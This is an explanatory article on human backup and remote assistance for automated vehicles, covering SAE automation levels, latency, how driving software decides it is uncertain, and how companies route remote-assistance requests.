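# Human backup and remote assistance for automated vehicles that are uncertain

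## What human backup means in automated driving

Human backup is any person, in the vehicle or at a remote centre, whom the operator of an automated vehicle relies on to resolve situations that its software cannot. The software uses signals from cameras and other sensors to estimate where the lanes run, what the nearby objects are, and where those objects will be in a few seconds. These estimates can be uncertain, for example when a sheet of plastic in the lane looks solid or a road crew has moved the lane markings overnight.

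The reasoning behind it is short:

1. Software that interprets road scenes is sometimes uncertain.
2. People are good at making sense of odd scenes.
3. So the vehicle can pass its uncertain cases to a person.

In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) describe remote support as using human judgement when parts of the vehicle's processing "fail or produce uncertain results". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on letters to seven American companies and similarly describes remote staff stepping in when a vehicle cannot proceed or is unsure how to.

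A common example shows the argument for human backup at its strongest. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A person at a remote centre looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. This works only because the car marked its judgement as uncertain, had already stopped, and faced an object that would stay there for as long as the person needed to look. If the software had classified a concrete block as a bag with high confidence, it would have sent no request. That is an unflagged error, a wrong judgement that the system does not mark as uncertain; a flagged error is one that it does mark. The argument covers only flagged errors that leave time for a reply.

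### The driving task and the levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, supplies most of the vocabulary in this field. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what happens there and planning manoeuvres. The task does not include choosing the destination. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. It operates within an operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed it, such as controlled-access freeways in slow traffic and fair weather.

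SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver performs at least part of the dynamic driving task and watches the road throughout. From Level 3 upward, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task while switched on. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A Level 3 system needs a person who will take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop without help. Level 5 removes the limits on the operational design domain.

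Human backup is therefore part of what keeps a Level 3 vehicle safe, while at Level 4, by definition, it only helps the vehicle continue its trip. A vehicle that sometimes needs a remote person to perform its fallback is Level 3, even if no one is inside.

SAE International states that an automation level expresses the manufacturer's design intention and that no practicable set of tests could verify it. When a company calls its robotaxi Level 4, it is claiming that the vehicle stays safe even if nobody answers its request for help, and that claim still needs evidence.

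### Four arrangements

Four arrangements go by the name of human backup, and they differ in who drives and who watches.

| Arrangement | Who performs the dynamic driving task | Who watches the road | What brings the person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Levels 1 and 2) | Driver and system together | The driver, constantly | The driver's own judgement |
| Occupant on call (Level 3) | The ADS, until the occupant takes over | The ADS | A takeover request, or an obvious fault in the vehicle |
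| Remote agent who advises | The ADS | The ADS, sometimes with the agent | Usually a request from the vehicle |
| Remote driver | The remote driver, wholly or in part | The remote driver, usually through cameras | A request, or a decision to drive that stretch remotely |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, is an everyday example of supervision. If the gap starts closing on a curve, the driver sees it and brakes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles far more of the driving, but it also requires constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out. A supervising driver can step in without a request from the system, and so can in principle catch errors it doesn't flag. However, the driver has to keep watching a system that is mostly right.

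The occupant on call may look away from the road. For example, a commuter in a freeway jam might let a Level 3 feature drive. When the car reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in J3016), and the commuter takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. SAE International expects the ADS to keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. It also compares the occupant to someone who responds to a fire alarm without having listened for it. The comparison is fair, but it only holds if the car issues the request. Whoever sits in the driver's seat has this role, even if that person has improperly fallen asleep.

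In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives information or advice to an ADS, which keeps driving. For example, a robotaxi meets unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot get past. A remote agent sends it a new path around them, and the vehicle drives the path itself. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its agents this way in *Advice, not control* (2026), stating that they answer specific requests, do not continuously monitor vehicles, and send information that the ADS can use or reject.

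A remote driver performs some or all of the dynamic driving task over a network. For example, if a delivery vehicle on a campus parks itself after a fault, a remote driver can drive it back to the yard. Tesla told the senator's office that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Every steering correction has to cross the network, so delay matters much more than it does when remote staff only give advice.

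Shi and colleagues divide the vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting, and distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the human input enters. If it enters at sensing or planning, it is assistance, and the ADS still executes the driving. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, it is remote driving. Under this distinction, using a steering wheel does not by itself make someone a remote driver. A person could turn a wheel at a desk to indicate that the dark patch ahead is a shadow, and this would be assistance as long as the software treated the movement as information about the scene.

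Companies have an interest in where the line between remote assistance and remote driving is drawn. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its remote staff do not directly control, steer or drive the vehicles, and adds that one group, the Event Response Team, could move a stopped vehicle. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, rejects the distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the real question is whether the robotaxi and the remote agent together are acceptably safe.

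Koopman has the stronger argument on safety. The agent who calls the object an empty bag doesn't operate the brakes, but that judgement decides whether the car hits something. Shi and colleagues themselves warn that when an agent sends a vehicle into an area where it had detected an object, the advice may lead the ADS to ignore the object, which weakens the vehicle's own collision avoidance. They conclude that the agent must then watch continuously, although watching is optional within the operational design domain. The distinction between remote driving and advising is still useful for identifying what can go wrong, such as bad steering by a remote driver or an adviser's mistake about what is there.

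### Latency and response time

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, add that a remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, if the ADS requests help early enough, whereas advice works only once the vehicle has stopped. Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving, and the comparison suits its product. The claim that the vehicle must stop first also seems too strong as a strict rule. The trucking company Aurora, in its reply to the senator, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, which implies that the truck can still be moving when it sends the request. But advice takes long enough to arrive that it generally works only if the scene doesn't change in the meantime.

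Two quantities are easy to confuse here. Latency is the time a message takes to cross the network, one way unless stated otherwise. Response time runs from the vehicle's request to the arrival of usable advice:

response time = latency out + queueing + reading the scene + deciding + latency back

Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, and compares the connection to the blink of an eye. The agent's decision may take much longer than the connection. Suppose, for illustration, that no other vehicle is waiting and the agent needs ten seconds to look and decide. At 150 milliseconds each way, the total response time is 10.3 seconds, and the network accounts for about 3 per cent of it. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover about 143 metres in that time, including about 4 metres due to network latency. Using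 an agent abroad would add 0.2 seconds.

Public discussion has mostly been about network delay, which is a small part of the total response time. Senator Edward J. Markey's questionnaire, reproduced in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), asked for more than that: the time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to interact, and the time from human intervention until the vehicle executes the instruction. Read literally, even these leave out the time the person spends thinking. Aurora gave no figure. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave a network latency of 100 to 140 milliseconds. Markey's office then compared the companies by latency and treated milliseconds as potentially decisive in a dangerous situation. They can be when a person is driving the vehicle remotely. But when a remote agent only gives advice, a hazard that develops in tenths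 of a second is over before the agent has understood the scene, and a faster network would not change that.

These latency figures are typical values, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Doubling a one-way figure doesn't reliably give the round-trip latency, because the delay can differ by direction. Motional, for example, reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent and 80 milliseconds from agent to vehicle.

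### A stop and a minimal risk condition

Since answers take seconds or longer, the vehicle usually stops while it waits. A car that halts at a red light, or in front of the bag, is still performing the dynamic driving task, whereas a minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that the vehicle reaches after a fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may park on the shoulder or stop in its current path.

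SAE International distinguishes a third case, which it calls a failure mitigation strategy. If a catastrophic failure such as total power loss has disabled the ADS, or if a Level 3 occupant never responds, the vehicle may have a separate function that brings it to a controlled stop wherever it is. All three cases can look the same to a driver approaching from behind, who sees a car stopped in the lane. Stopping alone therefore does not show that a vehicle reached a minimal risk condition. "Minimal" means only the lowest risk available at that place and time, so a stop that is harmless on a quiet street may be dangerous on a freeway.

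### The chain from doubt to action

Remote assistance has six steps. The vehicle notices a problem, asks for help, and waits safely. A remote assistant answers, and the vehicle checks the answer and acts on it. The other arrangements shorten or rearrange this sequence. A supervising driver, not the vehicle, must notice the problem, and in remote driving the person who answers also acts.

Some links matter more than others. A lost request or a slow agent causes only a delay, provided that the vehicle can wait safely. Aurora makes this point when it writes that a missing reply should not affect the truck's safety. The first link has no such safeguard, because a vehicle that does not detect a problem will not wait for help. The check is supposed to protect against wrong answers, and all seven companies assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites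 a finding by federal investigators that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

Each link breaks in its own way:

1. Notice: if the ADS does not mark its reading as uncertain, it drives on that reading and no remote agent learns of the problem.
2. Ask: if the request goes out too late or never arrives, the person who could have resolved the scene has no chance to.
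3. Wait safely: if the vehicle cannot hold a safe state for the whole response time, the crash can come while the agent is still looking.
4. Answer: if the person misreads the scene, or describes one that has since changed, the vehicle receives bad advice in place of its own doubt.
5. Check: if the ADS accepts advice that its own sensors contradict, the agent's mistake becomes the vehicle's.
6. Act: if the vehicle carries out sound advice badly, a correct answer still ends in a wrong manoeuvre.

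## How a driving system decides that it is uncertain

A driving system asks for help when a number its software computes crosses a limit its engineers have set. The number may be the confidence score of one detected object, the spread between several models' answers, or the time the vehicle has spent behind an obstacle. None of these numbers measures error directly, because the software has no correct answers to check its judgements against while it drives. If a judgement is wrong but the number stays within the limit, the system does not flag the error.

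### From a score to a request

An object detector takes a camera image, or the cloud of points from a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and outputs boxes. Each box has a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Detectors produce more candidate boxes than there are objects, so the software discards every box that scores below a threshold set by engineers. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers commonly choose the threshold by a measure such as the F1 score, which balances the share of reported boxes that are real against the share of real objects that the detector reports. F1 does not account for how serious the consequences of each mistake are. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that a false alarm may cause a needless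 slowdown, while a missed pedestrian may cause a collision.

After discarding the low-scoring boxes, the software needs a second rule to decide which of the remaining ones warrant a request for help. Suppose it drops boxes that score below 0.2, acts on those above 0.9 and treats the rest as uncertain. A shape that scores 0.6 would trigger a request if it were in the vehicle's lane, but not if it were on a lawn, where it does not affect the route. A shape that scores 0.15 would not trigger a request in either place, because the software would already have discarded it.

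### Calibration

The rule above assumes that the detector's scores are calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, engineers group predictions by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share that was correct, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If boxes scored around 0.9 are right only 60 per cent of the time, that group has a gap of 0.3.

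Engineers can correct the scores afterwards with labelled data, but *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) notes that these corrections fail when conditions differ from those in the data. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports a detector whose calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Detectors of the YOLO family, which process an image in a single pass, had low calibration error in all conditions.

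A low calibration error is weaker evidence of a detector's reliability than it seems. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that detectors output many boxes with scores near zero, which can dominate the average, and that missed objects have no confidence score. A detector could therefore miss half the pedestrians and still be perfectly calibrated on the boxes it outputs.

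### The reject option

Even with calibrated scores, someone has to decide how much doubt justifies a question. The standard answer comes from C. K. Chow, whose rule of 1970 gave classifiers a "reject option", the option to decline to answer. Let p be the probability that the judgement is right, E the cost of acting on a wrong one, and Q the cost of asking. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, so the system should ask when

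(1 − p)E > Q, or equivalently p < 1 − c, where c = Q/E.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, in which the system acts whenever p is above 0.8. It acts whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so it doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether p is above 0.8.

If a wrong judgement in driving is 500 times as bad as asking a question, c is 0.002 and the system should ask whenever p falls below 0.998. It must then distinguish judgements that are right 99.7 per cent of the time from those that are right 99.9 per cent of the time. To check that it can, engineers would need thousands of labelled cases near the threshold, in every kind of weather.

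Chow's rule also treats Q as fixed and assumes that asking removes the error. In driving, Q is small for a car at the kerb and large for one that has to stop in a freeway lane, and asking does not help if the hazard arrives before the answer.

### Ten thousand judgements

Later work on selective prediction, the study of models that may abstain, describes such a system by its coverage and its selective risk. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines coverage as the share of cases on which the model makes a prediction. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every error counts the same.

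An illustrative system makes 10,000 judgements, 100 of them wrong. Its flag marks 80 of the errors and 198 (2 per cent) of the 9,900 correct judgements. People therefore receive 278 questions, 198 of them needless. The vehicle acts on the other 9,722 judgements without asking, so coverage is 97.2 per cent. Twenty of those judgements are wrong, so selective risk is 20/9,722, or 0.21 per cent, compared with an error rate of 1 per cent without the flag.

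That is a large improvement, and the flag in this example is a good one. Still, 71 per cent of the questions are needless, because correct judgements outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 and even a small false-alarm rate produces many alarms. The 20 remaining errors never reach a person, so better agents or faster networks cannot reduce them. (People will also answer some of the 80 wrongly.)

The engineers can move the threshold. The table shows how four settings might compare; the rates are again invented.

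| Errors flagged (of 100) | Correct judgements flagged (of 9,900) | Questions | Unflagged errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99 | 159 | 40 | 98.4% | 0.41% |
| 80 | 198 | 278 | 20 | 97.2% | 0.21% |
| 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 10 | 89.2% | 0.11% |
| 95 | 2,970 | 3,065 | 5 | 69.4% | 0.07% |

Each additional flagged error requires more needless questions than the last. Going from 60 to 80 flagged errors adds about 5 needless questions per extra error, going from 80 to 90 adds 79, and going from 90 to 95 adds 396. If an unflagged error is as bad as 100 needless questions, the third row, with 90 flagged errors, is the best of the four.

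Taylor and colleagues propose making this exchange rate an explicit setting in the earlier decision about whether to keep a box. The setting, λ, is the number of false alarms the user will accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being real, dropping it has an expected loss of pλ and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the software should keep it when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, it keeps any box with at least a 1 per cent chance of being real.

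The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk for every possible threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains how to draw it by sorting the judgements from most to least certain and computing the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on. Researchers often report the area under this curve, which is the average of those error rates. The area is a convenient way to rank methods, but it is not much use to a fleet operator because it gives 30 per cent coverage as much weight as 97 per cent, and no robotaxi could stop to ask about 70 per cent of its judgements.

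### Allowing for the person's own accuracy

A question is only worth asking if the person is likely to do better than the software. "Learning to defer" builds this into the rule. If the person answers a scene like this one correctly with probability h, the system should ask when

(1 − p)E > Q + (1 − h)E.

Chow's rule is the special case h = 1, in which the human is always right. Suppose a smeared camera lens gives the software a 6 per cent chance of error, and the penalty for asking is 2 per cent of the penalty for an error. Under Chow's rule, the vehicle should ask. But the remote agent sees the same smeared image and would be wrong 5 per cent of the time, which raises the expected penalty for asking to 7 per cent of the penalty for an error. That is more than the 6 per cent expected without asking, so the vehicle should act on the software's decision.

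In practice, engineers train a model on scenes for which they have both the right answer and the person's answer, and it learns which scenes to pass on without being given a value for h. One way is to give a classifier with n classes an extra output, "defer", and penalise that option during training according to the loss the person's answer would have incurred. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends this to several experts, each of which may be a person or another model. It also covers the case where the classifier already exists and engineers train only the part that chooses whom to ask by weighing each expert's accuracy against the cost of consulting it.

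Training can't minimise the number of errors because that number changes in jumps, so it minimises a smooth substitute. Much of the theory is about which substitutes lead to the right rule. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a substitute whose minimum, over all possible functions, agrees with the optimal rule. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) added a guarantee for restricted families of models. If some combination of classifier and deferral rule in the family makes no errors, minimising its substitute finds such a combination.

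Unlike a score alone, learned deferral can pick up patterns in where the model is confidently wrong. But a fleet's log contains human answers mainly for scenes that the vehicles flagged. To learn about the others, the operator would have to show people a sample of scenes on which the software was confident.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Instead of relying on one model's score, engineers can train several models and measure how far they disagree. In a deep ensemble, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it, each network starts from different random values and trains independently. When the output is a quantity such as distance, each network gives an estimate and a variance, and the total uncertainty has two parts:

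total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their estimates.

The first part reflects noise in the data, and the second reflects disagreement among the networks, which suggests that they have not learned enough about this kind of scene. If five networks estimate a cyclist's distance as 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, the standard deviation is about 0.6 metres. If their estimates are 12, 18, 20, 22 and 28 metres, the mean is still 20 but the standard deviation is 5.2 metres, and a threshold on the standard deviation would flag the estimate as uncertain.

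The same review calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, based on benchmarks from 2019 and 2020, but adds that their lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. They also perform worse on corrupted images. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under the strongest corruption, accuracy fell from 95 to 58 per cent and calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.206, though the ensemble was still the best of the methods compared.

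If the networks in an ensemble converge to similar solutions, their predictions will differ little even when they are inaccurate, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes in a study of engineering models. Engineers often build large models by fine-tuning a pretrained one, but according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to be too alike for the ensemble to help much. Mixing architectures is a partial remedy. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) found that mixed ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates when predicting where road users would go. But the networks usually still learn from the same labelled data, so if the labels never mark a low trailer as an obstacle, every network can learn to ignore it.

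### Unfamiliar objects

A classifier's scores compare only the classes it was trained on. If an armchair in the road looks more like a car than like a bicycle or a pedestrian, the classifier can label it "car" with high confidence because it has no "none of these" option. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to add that option by measuring how far an image region lies from the training data, or how weakly it activates every known class.

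Camera methods for detecting anomalous objects now do very well on standard benchmarks. *LARAD* (2026) reports a method that finds 95 per cent of the pixels on anomalous objects while wrongly marking 2.5 per cent of the normal ones, and gives a false-positive rate of 2.0 per cent for an earlier method, UNO. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) tested UNO and three other camera methods on its own new road recordings and found much higher false-positive rates at the same detection rate, from 62 per cent for UNO to 78 per cent for the worst method.

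Part of that gap comes from labelling. STU counts car parks and the backs of traffic signs as normal, but the data these methods commonly train on leave them unlabelled. STU's LiDAR labels also do not line up perfectly with the camera image. The benchmark figures also have problems. One popular set, RoadAnomaly, has only 60 images, according to *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025). *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the usual protocol scores only the road and pavement, which hides false alarms elsewhere in the image. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows such false alarms from two older methods, which marked tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects.

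These percentages can't be converted directly into requests per hour, because the effect of the errors also depends on where they fall. If 2 per cent of normal road pixels are wrongly marked and they fall in a few clumps, every frame might contain a false obstacle. A simple filter might remove the same number of errors if they were scattered along the edges of objects.

Unfamiliarity is also different from error. An object detector can handle a strange-looking truck correctly and miss an ordinary pedestrian behind a parked van. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared three standard unfamiliarity detectors with a monitor trained to predict missed people, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. Each monitor rejected images that looked unsafe, with its threshold set to reject 5 per cent of safe images in a separate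 sample. The object detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in the full set of test images, about 65 per cent of those in the images that each unfamiliarity detector accepted, and 84.5 per cent of those in the images that the trained monitor accepted.

### Missed objects

When a detector misses an object, it produces no box and therefore no score to compare with a threshold. The natural fix is to lower the detector's threshold so that it keeps more boxes, and Taylor and colleagues measured the drawbacks of doing this in bad weather. They allowed the detector to miss 20 per cent of objects and set the threshold using conformal risk control, a method that relies on labelled images and makes a small correction for sample size. With 100 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2 per cent of objects in the sample. The method then guarantees that the detector will miss at most 20 per cent, on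 average, in new images of the same kind.

How well a threshold works depends heavily on whether it was fitted to the same kind of conditions in which it is used. On DAWN, a set of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, one threshold for all weather missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses within the allowed rate in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On the larger BDD100K driving set, a threshold fitted to clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night, and bringing misses back to the allowed rate produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any remote centre could handle. Separate thresholds require the vehicle to identify the weather it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators in this work did not isolate fog.

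*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that flags uncertainty based on the conditions the vehicle is operating in. The monitor learns readable rules from cases where perception worked or failed, for example that perception is trustworthy on a clear day on a city street with a certain image contrast. An operator can use such a rule to decide when to stop trusting a camera, but not to identify which pedestrian the camera missed.

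Other monitors use the detector's activations, the numbers its intermediate layers produce, whose patterns may differ when the detector is about to miss something. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor on activations from a LiDAR detector over short sequences of frames. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side, which happened in 918 frames.

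The best version of the monitor raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the good frames when it caught 50 per cent of the error frames. The false-alarm rate rose to 50 per cent when it caught 80 per cent of the errors, and to 76 per cent when it caught 95 per cent. The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at identifying error frames. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and the highest score among many objects tends to be high.

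The worked example above assumed a flag that catches 80 per cent of errors and marks 2 per cent of correct judgements. At the false-alarm rate in this experiment, it would mark about 4,970 correct judgements rather than 198. The comparison is rough, because TRIM judges whole frames and successive alarms could merge into one question. Many of the missed objects may also have been harmless. But the 80 per cent setting gives about 2,560 false alarms in only 50 minutes of recorded driving. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supplement to other evidence.

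Camera results look better, at least on some data. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, also use internal activations to predict whether a frame contains a missed object, and they suggest takeover requests as one possible response. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the probability that a random error frame gets a higher alarm score than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is chance. TRIM's best figure was 0.70. Keser and Knoll reached 0.84 and 0.91 with two detectors on KITTI, an older urban driving dataset, and 0.72 and 0.80 on the more varied BDD100K.

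At the chosen thresholds, Keser and Knoll's monitor missed between 3 and 21 per cent of the error frames. The combination with the best ranking score, 0.91, missed 21 per cent, while a simpler method with a worse score missed only 6 per cent in the same case. So a good ranking score does not guarantee that a monitor will perform well at the threshold a vehicle would use. They do not report false-alarm rates at these thresholds, which an operator would need to know to staff a remote centre.

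### Disagreement between sensors

Cameras and LiDAR fail in different ways, so a vehicle can run a separate detector on each and flag objects that only one reports. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera detector and one LiDAR detector over 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, which gives an idea of how much this method could catch.

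| Distance | Found by both | Found by one only | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% |

The detectors disagree only about the objects in the middle column. Over all distances, these make up half of the objects that at least one detector missed. Within 10 metres they make up about four fifths, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, which is too little time to consult anyone. Disagreement is also too common for a vehicle to send a question about every instance. These figures leave out phantom objects that one sensor reports and the other doesn't, because the database contains only real objects.

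The figures probably overstate what a complete driving system would miss, because Cao and colleagues count a badly placed box as a miss, and a vehicle combines its sensors and follows objects over time. But the last column shows that two sensors can miss the same object. This happened most often with small objects, including 46 per cent of the bicycles. A single cause can also disrupt both camera and LiDAR. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light that did this significantly increased safety violations.

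### Missing evidence

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words and could in principle report that they cannot tell. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this by asking each question twice, once with the images needed to answer it and once with some of them removed, when the correct response is to abstain. For example, a single still image may show a car clearly without showing whether it is moving.

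Across 2,830 such pairs, five models answered anyway in 30 to 71 per cent of the cases where the evidence was missing, and abstained needlessly in 7 to 17 per cent of the cases where it was present. After training on similar pairs, two of the models answered without sufficient evidence in under 2 per cent of cases, which suggests that models can learn to abstain. However, the training and the test removed evidence by the same procedure, and on a real road evidence will be missing in other ways. The trained models also still failed to answer correctly in roughly 17 per cent of the cases where they had all the evidence they needed.

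### Blocked paths

The planner, which chooses the vehicle's route through the scene, can request human help even when the perception system has identified everything with high confidence. Suppose a van is parked across the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line. The software identifies the van and the line correctly but finds no permitted path, so after a set time it sends a request. The uncertainty is about what the vehicle is allowed to do, and because the vehicle has already stopped, there is usually time for an answer.

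A fixed timer is a crude way to decide when to ask for help, and a planner could learn this instead. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that can get stuck or make poor progress, and a remote operator who can send it waypoints. The robot's software estimates how well it would do by continuing alone and how well it would do with help. The second estimate accounts for the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress in the current situation. This method applies the idea of "learning to defer" to a whole course of action.

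SAE International's definition of remote assistance covers the blocked path, because it applies when the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) objects that such a situation could already carry unreasonable risk. A vehicle still moving towards the obstacle would be an example.

The planner can trigger a request for human help when the software mistakes an empty bag for a solid object blocking the path. It does not trigger one when the software fails to detect a solid object, because the path then appears clear.

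## What happens to a request for remote assistance

When a low confidence score or a blocked path triggers a request, the vehicle sends it to a remote centre, where software assigns it to an agent. Letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026 give the fullest public accounts of what happens from then until the vehicle acts. His office published them in a single file, which opens with Interiano's letter for Aurora. The companies were describing their own products to a critic and gave very few numbers, but several explained the procedure in some detail.

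### From the trigger to an agent

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The ADS sends a request to an agent to find out which lane the cones close. It keeps driving and collecting sensor data while it waits, so it may resolve the question without the agent, for instance if the truck in front moves and the rest of the cones become visible. In its letter to the senator, Waymo states that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers.

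One reason may be that Waymo's software sends requests early. It sends them in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if the ADS could confidently proceed. Most of these requests are unnecessary, but they do little harm while the car can keep moving, and they give the agent a head start if the car gets stuck.

In Motional's example, the vehicle meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area and stops before asking for help. It sends the agent some context and its own plan. Motional says that its vehicles are typically stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges, which suggests that its agents deal mostly with problems that can wait. If the agent can't resolve the situation, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it. Tesla also lets passengers start a request, and the agent then talks to them over an audio link.

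Waymo's software gives each request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of task. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or dirty, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each agent's account opens only the tools that agent has qualified to use. After replying, the agent returns to what Waymo calls the "work assignment pool" to wait for a request from another vehicle. Tesla's agents likewise watch a queue and can connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns it to them. Zoox says its agents monitor the fleet but become involved in the driving only on request. When its agents get too busy, Zoox can bring in more of them, move sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

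Waymo gives the average time from request to reply as "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the agent's reading and typing. It does not say how many seconds, or how it counts requests that the ADS resolves before the agent replies. If the average covers only answered requests, it describes the minority that the ADS could not resolve quickly by itself.

### What the agent sees

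An agent from a pool has not followed the trip and has to make sense of the scene from scratch. Waymo shows its agents live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS perceives, and lets them rewind the video. Rewinding helps when the live view isn't enough, for example to tell whether the van ahead has just stopped or has been there all along. Zoox's letter describes a tool that lets agents see and hear what the ADS does and see what it plans to do next. Motional's agents have access to the exterior cameras and sensors but not to the cabin.

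The three-dimensional picture shows the software's interpretation of the scene, so it omits any object the software missed. The agent can find that object only in the video, and only by looking beyond the subject of the request. An agent answering a question about cones has no particular reason to search the pavement for a pedestrian. Remote assistance could therefore correct an unflagged error if the vehicle happened to request help with something else nearby, but nothing in the procedure makes this likely.

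### The possible replies

An agent may answer the question about the cones with just the name of a lane. Waymo's agents can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car meets a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The ADS does not normally drive across private driveways, so an agent guides the car to make room for the truck to get through.

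In other replies, the agent approves a plan that the vehicle has already worked out. Motional's agent can accept the plan that came with the request or suggest a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Such an approval lifts a restriction that engineers had set. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated version of this, in which the operator adjusts the planner's constraints and the vehicle then computes a path that it would otherwise have ruled out. In the case of the van parked across the lane, the agent would in effect be permitting the vehicle to cross the solid line.

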